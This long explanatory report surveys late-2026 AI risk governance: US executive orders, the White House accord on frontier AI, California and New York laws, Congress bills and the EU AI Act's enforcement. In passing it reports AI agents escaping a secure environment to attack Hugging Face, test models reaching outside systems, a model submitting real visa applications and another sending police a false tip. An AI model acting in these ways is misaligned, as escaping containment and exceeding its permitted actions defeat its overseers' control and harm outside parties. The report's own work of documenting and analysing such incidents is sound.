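# Is There a Plan for Managing AI's Risks? National Strategies, Proposals for an International Agency, and the Obstacles to Both

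## What would count as a plan for managing AI's risks?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai in China. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and work as an "agent", taking actions on a computer with little human input. Governments want the benefits of these systems and also have to decide what to do about the dangers. Many people say there is no plan for managing these dangers, but they often mean different things, so it helps to settle what the dangers are and what a plan would have to contain.

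### Three kinds of risk

Misuse is harm that people do with an AI model's help. In February 2026 an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread cyberattack, according to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The attacker reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had no second login step. AI therefore mainly helped an unskilled person exploit many old security holes. In covert tests for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, GAO staff also used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans.

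Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably steer or stop them. The closest real example is probably from July 2026, when OpenAI agents got out of a supposedly secure internal environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, expects much worse. He said in an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that loss of control is more likely than not if companies keep racing each other.

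Ordinary AI products that millions of people use can harm society at large, even without an attacker or a disobedient model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of lawsuits against OpenAI, Google and others over suicides, in which families claim that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. In one, Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI removed model protections over time. Other harms of this kind, such as effects on education or a few firms gaining too much power, are harder to measure or attribute to one company.

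These risks have to be handled by different people. A cyber agency can pursue a hacker, but it has little to do with how a chatbot talks to its users. A wrongful-death suit doesn't help with an AI agent running out of control on a company's own research computers. So a government may be well prepared for one kind of risk and have nothing ready for another.

### Who says that there is no plan?

The best-documented version of the claim is about companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, publishes its Index twice a year. For the latest edition, from July 2026, a panel of seven AI and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas. One of these, "existential safety", includes a company's strategy for keeping control of very advanced AI, among other things. In that area, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D,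 and the other six failed. (The summary lists the highest grade as C-, which does not match the table of grades.) The panel concluded that no industry leader has a credible plan to control the systems it is building.

The answer depends heavily on whether a plan must be "credible" to count. The panel found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, but one reviewer called Anthropic's mitigation plan "sensible but entirely inadequate", which implies that Anthropic has one. The grades also have limits, because the reviewers worked mostly from public documents, four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, and the evidence stops on June 3, 2026. The institute has its own position in the debate too, since one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Still, all the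 companies in the previous edition also got Ds and Fs for existential safety, as Kulp (2025) reported in *Fortune*.

Others make the same charge less formally. *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo and others published with the AI Futures Project in July 2026, argues that the industry "has no remotely adequate plan" for superintelligence because it has convinced itself that it can work out control along the way. Tolga Bilge of the campaign group ControlAI makes a narrower complaint in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026), citing a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. If the report is right, OpenAI had a written framework but no longer had the team meant to apply it.

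Scott Alexander, a blogger who did some of the writing for *AI 2040*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that "Nobody has a plan", and he included governments and more or less everyone else. He meant that existing proposals are things like "regulate a little more" or "regulate a little less", and that the people making them cannot describe what AI going well would look like. Most government strategies on any subject would fall short of this standard, but it seems fair to want a description of the desired outcome.

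In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote that as of August 2025 governments had not mounted anything like a serious response to superintelligence. They thought nearly everyone in power was imagining that somebody else would solve the problem. By July 2026 the Index's panel, though otherwise critical, could name independent audit requirements in Illinois and the European Union's AI Act as real levers, provided that officials enforce them.

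At a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, as AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His request implies that the world lacks such a shared framework, though individual countries may have their own plans.

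### Principles, strategies, laws and emergency plans

Part of the confusion comes from calling very different documents "plans". A statement of principles sets out what its signatories value or hope for, and nobody can enforce it. The Barbados summit produced one, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua reported that it urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

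A strategy sets goals and assigns particular people to work towards them. It can direct the agencies of the government that issued it, but it usually cannot bind private companies. To do that, a government needs a law, which courts and regulators can enforce.

A bill gives the government no new powers until it passes, though bills are easy to mistake for laws in news coverage. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals on frontier AI in the US Congress in early December 2026, one of which was still a discussion draft. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

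An emergency plan sets out who makes decisions in the first hours and days after something goes wrong, whom they call and what they may switch off. A strategy can reasonably be less specific. The US homeland security strategy of 2002, for example, had a goal of recovering from attacks, under that an objective on emergency preparedness, and under that an initiative to prepare for chemical, biological and nuclear decontamination. An emergency plan would also have to specify which team goes to the site on the day of an attack and who can order an evacuation.

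### A yardstick from 2004

GAO ran into the same problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the Bush administration published seven national strategies that dealt at least partly with terrorism. Congress wanted to know whether they were any good, and there was no accepted standard for a national strategy. GAO staff therefore read statutes, budget-office guidance, the reports of national commissions and their own earlier work, and grouped the elements that came up most often. Yim (2004), in *Combating Terrorism*, presented the result to a House subcommittee as six desirable characteristics:

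1. Purpose, scope and methodology: why the strategy exists, what it covers and how its authors developed it.
2. Problem definition and risk assessment: which problems and threats it addresses.
3. Goals, subordinate objectives, activities and performance measures: what it should achieve, by what steps, and how anyone will measure progress.
4. Resources, investments and risk management: what it will cost, who pays and where the money should go.
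5. Organizational roles, responsibilities and coordination: who does the work and how they coordinate it. Yim summed this up as the question of "who is in charge".
6. Integration and implementation: how it fits with other strategies and with the more detailed plans below it.

The seven strategies varied in how well they met the six characteristics. None covered every element of resources or of integration, and none estimated what it would cost to carry out. The 2002 National Security Strategy lacked five of the characteristics entirely and only partly met the sixth, on goals. That strategy and the one for combating terrorism often assigned tasks to "the United States" without naming an agency.

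GAO marked leniently, giving a strategy full credit for a characteristic if it explicitly mentioned every element, even with little detail. A strategy can therefore meet the criteria on paper and still fail in practice. Yim acknowledged this, calling strategies starting points for more detailed plans. The list of characteristics was GAO's first attempt and rested partly on its staff's judgement.

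For AI, the list needs some rearranging. The six questions below keep most of it, in plainer words.

| Question for an AI plan | What it takes from GAO's list |
|---|---|
| Which risks and goals does it cover? | Purpose and scope; problem definition; goals |
| Who is responsible? | Organizational roles |
| What can they compel? | "Tools of government", a minor item under resources |
| What triggers action? | No direct counterpart |
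| What money and staff are there? | Resources and investments |
| How is it checked and joined up with others? | Performance measures; coordination; integration |

The two questions in the middle are the main changes. GAO mentioned regulations, standards and tax incentives only as ways to get outside organisations to contribute their own resources. With AI, private companies build the technology that the government is worried about, so what officials can force those companies to do should be a separate question.

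Setting triggers for a pause in advance matters because a model's abilities can change with each release, and a stopping point is hard to agree on in the middle of a race. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed an option to slow or pause frontier development, on condition that well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time. The Future of Life Institute found that neither company had defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

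### The six questions applied to aircraft

Civil aviation has an answer to each question, though it has no single document called "the plan". In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A manufacturer must show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that a new airliner's design meets published safety standards. Airlines cannot put the airliner into passenger service until the FAA approves the design. The goal, the responsible agency and its power over the manufacturer are all clear.

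The FAA can also ground an aircraft that is already in service. Under its regulations, the agency issues a binding directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and thinks the same condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The FAA has roughly 45,000 employees for this and its other work, including air traffic control.

A separate and much smaller body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It cannot ground an aircraft or write safety rules, but it is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA's work. The Secretary of Transportation must reply to its recommendations within 90 days. Under international rules, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the country that designed or built the aircraft can take part.

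Good answers to these questions will not prevent every disaster, but they do mean that someone has the authority to halt use of the technology when one happens. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later criticised the FAA for handing too much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, which is a failure on the checking question. The answers to the other questions worked better, though slowly. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the FAA followed two days later, and the MAX did not carry passengers in the United States again until Boeing had changed its flight-control software.

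### What AI has in place of a flight test

The nearest thing to a flight test for AI is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, before or after release. For example, an evaluator might check whether a model can break into a practice computer network. The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because engineers know fairly well what an airliner should do and how it can fail, while a general-purpose model may have abilities that nobody thought to test. A developer also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas an airline can keep a grounded aircraft in its hangar.

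Regulators also want to identify which models to examine, preferably before training is finished, so many rules refer to compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute is easier to measure than danger, but it is a rough substitute. Astral Codex Ten points out that chips and algorithms improve every year, so a model that needs a city-sized data centre today may later need only the hardware of a university lab. A fixed threshold would then miss some models it was meant to cover.

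Much of what companies now do about safety rests on voluntary commitments, public promises that are not themselves legally enforceable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours these commitments but does not think they are enough. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects that some government action "that binds everyone" will also be needed. Companies can go back on such commitments, and according to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that this voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

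Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do, which raises the issue of verification. Verification means checking, by technical or human means, that a party to an agreement is keeping it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do this for nuclear material. For an AI pause, inspectors would need a way to tell whether a data centre in another country was training a forbidden model or doing ordinary work.

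## Does the United States have a plan?

Most frontier models come from American companies, so US federal policy probably matters more for AI's risks than any other country's. That policy has changed direction repeatedly. The federal government made companies report on their largest models in 2023, dropped the requirement in January 2025, and began asking for early access to some models in June 2026. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so officials rely on executive orders, voluntary commitments, and older laws that Congress passed for other purposes.

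### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) at the end of October 2023. Its strongest provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supplies. Companies had to notify the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, explain how they protected it from theft, and share the results of their safety tests. But the order did not give officials the power to stop a release if they disliked the results.

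President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, and signed a replacement three days later. The new order, reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, describes existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation.

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, with sections on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. It would have done fairly well on GAO's criteria, because its goals were clear and most of its recommended actions named a responsible agency. Those actions included evaluating frontier models for national security risks, screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing for AI incidents. But few actions had deadlines, and the plan gave no overall cost. Its main purpose was to keep the United States ahead of China, and managing AI's risks was a smaller part.

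### The order of June 2, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. This prompted the next order, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that opposes much of what followed.

Trump planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but called off the ceremony at the last minute. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions reported calls to the president from his former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies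 two notable differences between the versions. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, and the signed order gives it up to 30. The signed order also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models", which it defines by their ability at cyber operations rather than by a compute threshold. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a classified process for measuring that ability and set the level above which a model is covered. The NSA's director decides which models meet it. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would therefore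 fall outside the order.

Developers of covered models can then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners", meaning the selected organisations that get it early. The public release might come some time after that, though news reports often describe the period simply as 30 days before release.

The order gives agencies little direction for those 30 days. It contains no list of required tests, no pass mark and no procedure for turning a model down. Officials can help the developer choose the trusted partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. In the same order, Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. CISA is supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive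 tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures seem intended to equip defenders before attackers have equally good tools. That makes sense as a policy on hacking, but it has little to do with whether a developer can control its own model.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 of the order may be read as authorising a mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance" for new models. The clause does not limit officials' other legal powers, and they used one to hold up a release ten days later.

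### How voluntary is the system?

On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, which removed both from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had planned an open launch, but the government asked it to start with a limited preview. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

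The Center for American Progress concludes from these events that the United States now has, in effect, a licensing system. OpenAI confirmed that it acted at the government's request. The think tank also says OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, which is a plausible guess about motives. The center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main objection is that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's without giving reasons or facing a court, and it notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over defence work.

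Some critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). He was referring to the administration's framework for reviewing models, which it presented to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others at the White House on August 4 and did not plan to publish.

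Nolan pieced together some of the framework's contents from reports and a person familiar with the briefing. It reportedly applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Companies are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and various administration officials review it, with no single agency in charge. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where even the developer's employees have limited access to it. These restrictions would be useful because a model can cause problems inside a company long before its public release.

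The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Officials would therefore review a closed American model but not a comparable open-weight one from DeepSeek or Alibaba, even though American officials worry most about Chinese models. Smaller American developers also complain that customers may come to prefer models the government has reviewed.

Twenty-eight organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but wanted the framework's standards, structure and requirements made public, partly so that Congress could use them to write a law.

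### The testing centre

The federal government already had a body for testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. The Biden administration created CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Like a typical AI safety or security institute, it studies and tests models but cannot block their release.

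The centre depends on agreements with developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, so that it could evaluate their abilities and risks and suggest improvements. It can also test open-weight models without permission. In September 2025 it reported that the DeepSeek models it had tested were less capable than leading American ones and far easier to trick into following malicious instructions.

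The June order does not mention CAISI. The lead agencies need only consult the Commerce Secretary, who takes part through NIST's director, while the NSA's director decides which models are covered. This shift probably brings in people who know more about hacking, but it also moves the work out of public view. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Nolan's readers that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The centre is also small. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, a tiny fraction of what the companies it tests spend on a single model.

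### The Joint Commitment of September 29

By September, concern had shifted from what hackers might do with AI to what the models were doing unprompted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. On September 29, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Trump prefers to call it "the White House Accord on Super Intelligence". He signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the name doesn't refer to AI far beyond human ability.

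Amodei signed for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed too, as did Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, lists what each company promised to have:

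1. Internal controls that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls as well.
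4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies already followed several of the practices, and that OpenAI's model had got past an internal barrier of just this kind before it attacked Hugging Face. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) observes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary. A company could also follow all four steps and still go on training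 a model that its auditor thought was dangerous, because none of the steps requires it to stop.

### Did Trump appoint the oversight committee?

Trump told reporters on the day of the signing that he was considering a 10-person AI safety committee and would name an "AI czar" by the end of the week. No such committee seems to have appeared under that name. On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, but it is not clear whether this is the committee he had in mind.

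Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Their seniority should help when agencies disagree. But they all have other jobs, and the Force has no statutory authority, as Stan pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It can't order a company to do anything unless one of its members already has the power to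 do so in their other job.

The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on October 15. That began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules. The administration was therefore still waiting for a basic assessment of the risks months after it had begun reviewing models. GAO's list puts these steps in the opposite order.

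The Force has moved faster on incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that, during a test, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The government processed none of them. The Force then told AI companies that they must disclose such incidents immediately, and assigned Michael to design a way to report them.

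On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for the same problem. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains them in detail. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine the limits its operator set. The definition excludes cases in which an outsider tricks the model into misbehaving. The agencies ask developers to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, to find the root cause of an incident and strengthen their controls before restarting the system, and to report near misses.

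These practices are probably the most useful thing the federal government has produced on loss of control, but reporting still depends on the company noticing the problem. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not detect it until late September. Hoefer also sees a conflict of interest, since a frank report could help a prosecutor or plaintiff prove what a company knew. The Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that come forward, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

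### Should the companies police themselves?

In the June order, Trump credited America's lead in AI to its industry and to his refusal to burden it with regulation. At the September signing, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and compared the accord to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks thought the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

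There is a reasonable case for self-regulation. Developers know their models better than any official does, and they can revise a shared standard in weeks, while Congress may take years to amend a law. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI open.

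Clayton may also let the industry set up its own standards body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar body for stockbrokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules and fines or expels firms that break them. But it works because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it and gives the commission power over its rules. Without a similar law, an AI standards body would have no power over a company that left.

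Critics doubt that the companies will act on safety warnings. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's internal team would not help if executives dismissed its warnings too. The outside auditor and the board committee might help, but the company chooses its auditor and the accord does not oblige it to publish the findings. The FAA had a similar problem when Boeing helped certify the 737 MAX, but it could at least ground the aircraft afterwards. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

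Self-policing is harder to trust when the government does not rely on it. In June, when officials thought a model was dangerous, they used export controls instead of leaving the matter to Anthropic. The present system combines very light general rules with an occasional, very heavy intervention. Companies might find a published rule easier to work under.

### State laws and the effort to override them

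States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law also protects whistleblowers.

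The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary commitment enforceable in court, although a company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. Neither state requires developers to get approval before a release. States can also use their general laws, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face.

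The administration wants a single national standard for AI. Under preemption, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again that November. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a group of government lawyers to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. In 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline for a law that would preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

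An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to do so. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law covers algorithmic discrimination, for example in hiring or lending, so a ruling might not affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has fought every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

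### Bills in Congress

The main attempt at a compromise came on June 4, 2026, when Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and in return require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the draft would also write some existing federal programmes into law.

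House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would have taken away powers that states were already using, and its audits, as described, included no power to act on a bad result.

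Later proposals are stricter. Trahan co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put civilians in charge of oversight. Hashim and colleagues counted three proposals, all of which included a power to block models and were still pending in early December. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further.

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats did well in the November midterms, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump could still veto legislation.

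### The answers to the six questions

The United States has a fairly clear plan for one danger, AI-assisted hacking, with responsible agencies, deadlines and a theory of how early access helps. For loss of control, it has voluntary reporting and the companies' promises. The June order and the September accord contain nothing specific on chatbots and self-harm, which leaves families to go to court and states to write their own rules.

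| Question | Federal policy in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which risks and goals does it cover? | Mainly hacking. The accord adds biological and chemical threats and unintended actions by models, but leaves them to the companies. |
| Who is responsible? | Clayton's Force coordinates policy and the NSA's director decides which models are covered. No single agency runs the reviews. |
| What can they compel? | Very little in general. Export controls can take a particular model off the market. |
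| What triggers action? | A secret level of hacking ability makes a model "covered", but the developer still chooses whether to submit it. There is no public trigger for a pause. |
| What money and staff are there? | The June order brings no new money and depends on existing budgets. The Force's leaders all have other full-time jobs. |
| How is it checked and joined up with others? | Companies choose their own auditors, who report to their boards. The review framework is unpublished, and Washington is trying to override the states. |

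## Do the European Union, China and Britain have plans?

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a law on frontier models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break it. China also has binding rules, but most concern what an AI service tells its users. Britain has a respected testing institute but has not passed a law obliging companies to cooperate with it.

### How the AI Act treats the largest models

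The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and applies in stages. Much of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for, and sets stricter requirements for those with "systemic risk". This means a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights, that comes specifically from the most capable models.

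A model falls into this group if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that any model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold has them, though the company can try to rebut this. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a smaller model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, part of the Commission's online guide to the law. The EU threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models. The Commission must amend the threshold when better chips and algorithms make that necessary.

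Companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, so officials should hear about it before release. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the main duties. A company must evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also protect the model and the computers that hold it from hackers.

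These duties are very general, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Its safety chapter names four risks that every company must consider: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU thus covers loss of control explicitly, unlike the American order of June 2026. A company following the Code gives the AI Office a report on each new model before release, and reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it. But each company decides how much risk is acceptable, so there is no common limit.

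Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, and Meta is the most prominent company that did not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet its duties under the Act. It has to show the Commission another adequate way of doing so, and it can expect more requests for information.

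### What can the Commission do to a company?

The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties did. Christoph describes three powers, each stronger than the last. The AI Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Finally, the Commission can require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

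The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines directly. This should avoid the uneven enforcement of the EU's data protection law, which is divided among 27 national authorities.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission only "may request" that a company withdraw a model, but a company that refused could be fined. This power is much clearer than the export controls that American officials used on Mythos. However, withdrawal affects only the EU market, so a company could keep training the model in California and selling it in Asia. The Act also does not require companies to get approval before a release. Advanced models must be evaluated before they reach the EU market, as the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen,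 said in her July 2026 *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, but the developers evaluate the models themselves.

Officials also prefer to start informally. The Service Desk's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the first tool of choice and adds that in this respect "nothing changes in August". A sensible argument for this approach is that a company talking openly to its regulator may reveal more than one preparing for a court case. The Commission handled its law on large online platforms in a similar way. Christoph notes that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

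The AI Office is small for the job. Before the enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain, in a report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Virkkunen has promised extra evaluation capacity, especially for cybersecurity, by 2027.

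### What did the digital omnibus postpone?

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the digital omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers specific products and uses, not general-purpose models. Rules for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring will now apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices will apply from August 2, 2028, a year late. Lawmakers said the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

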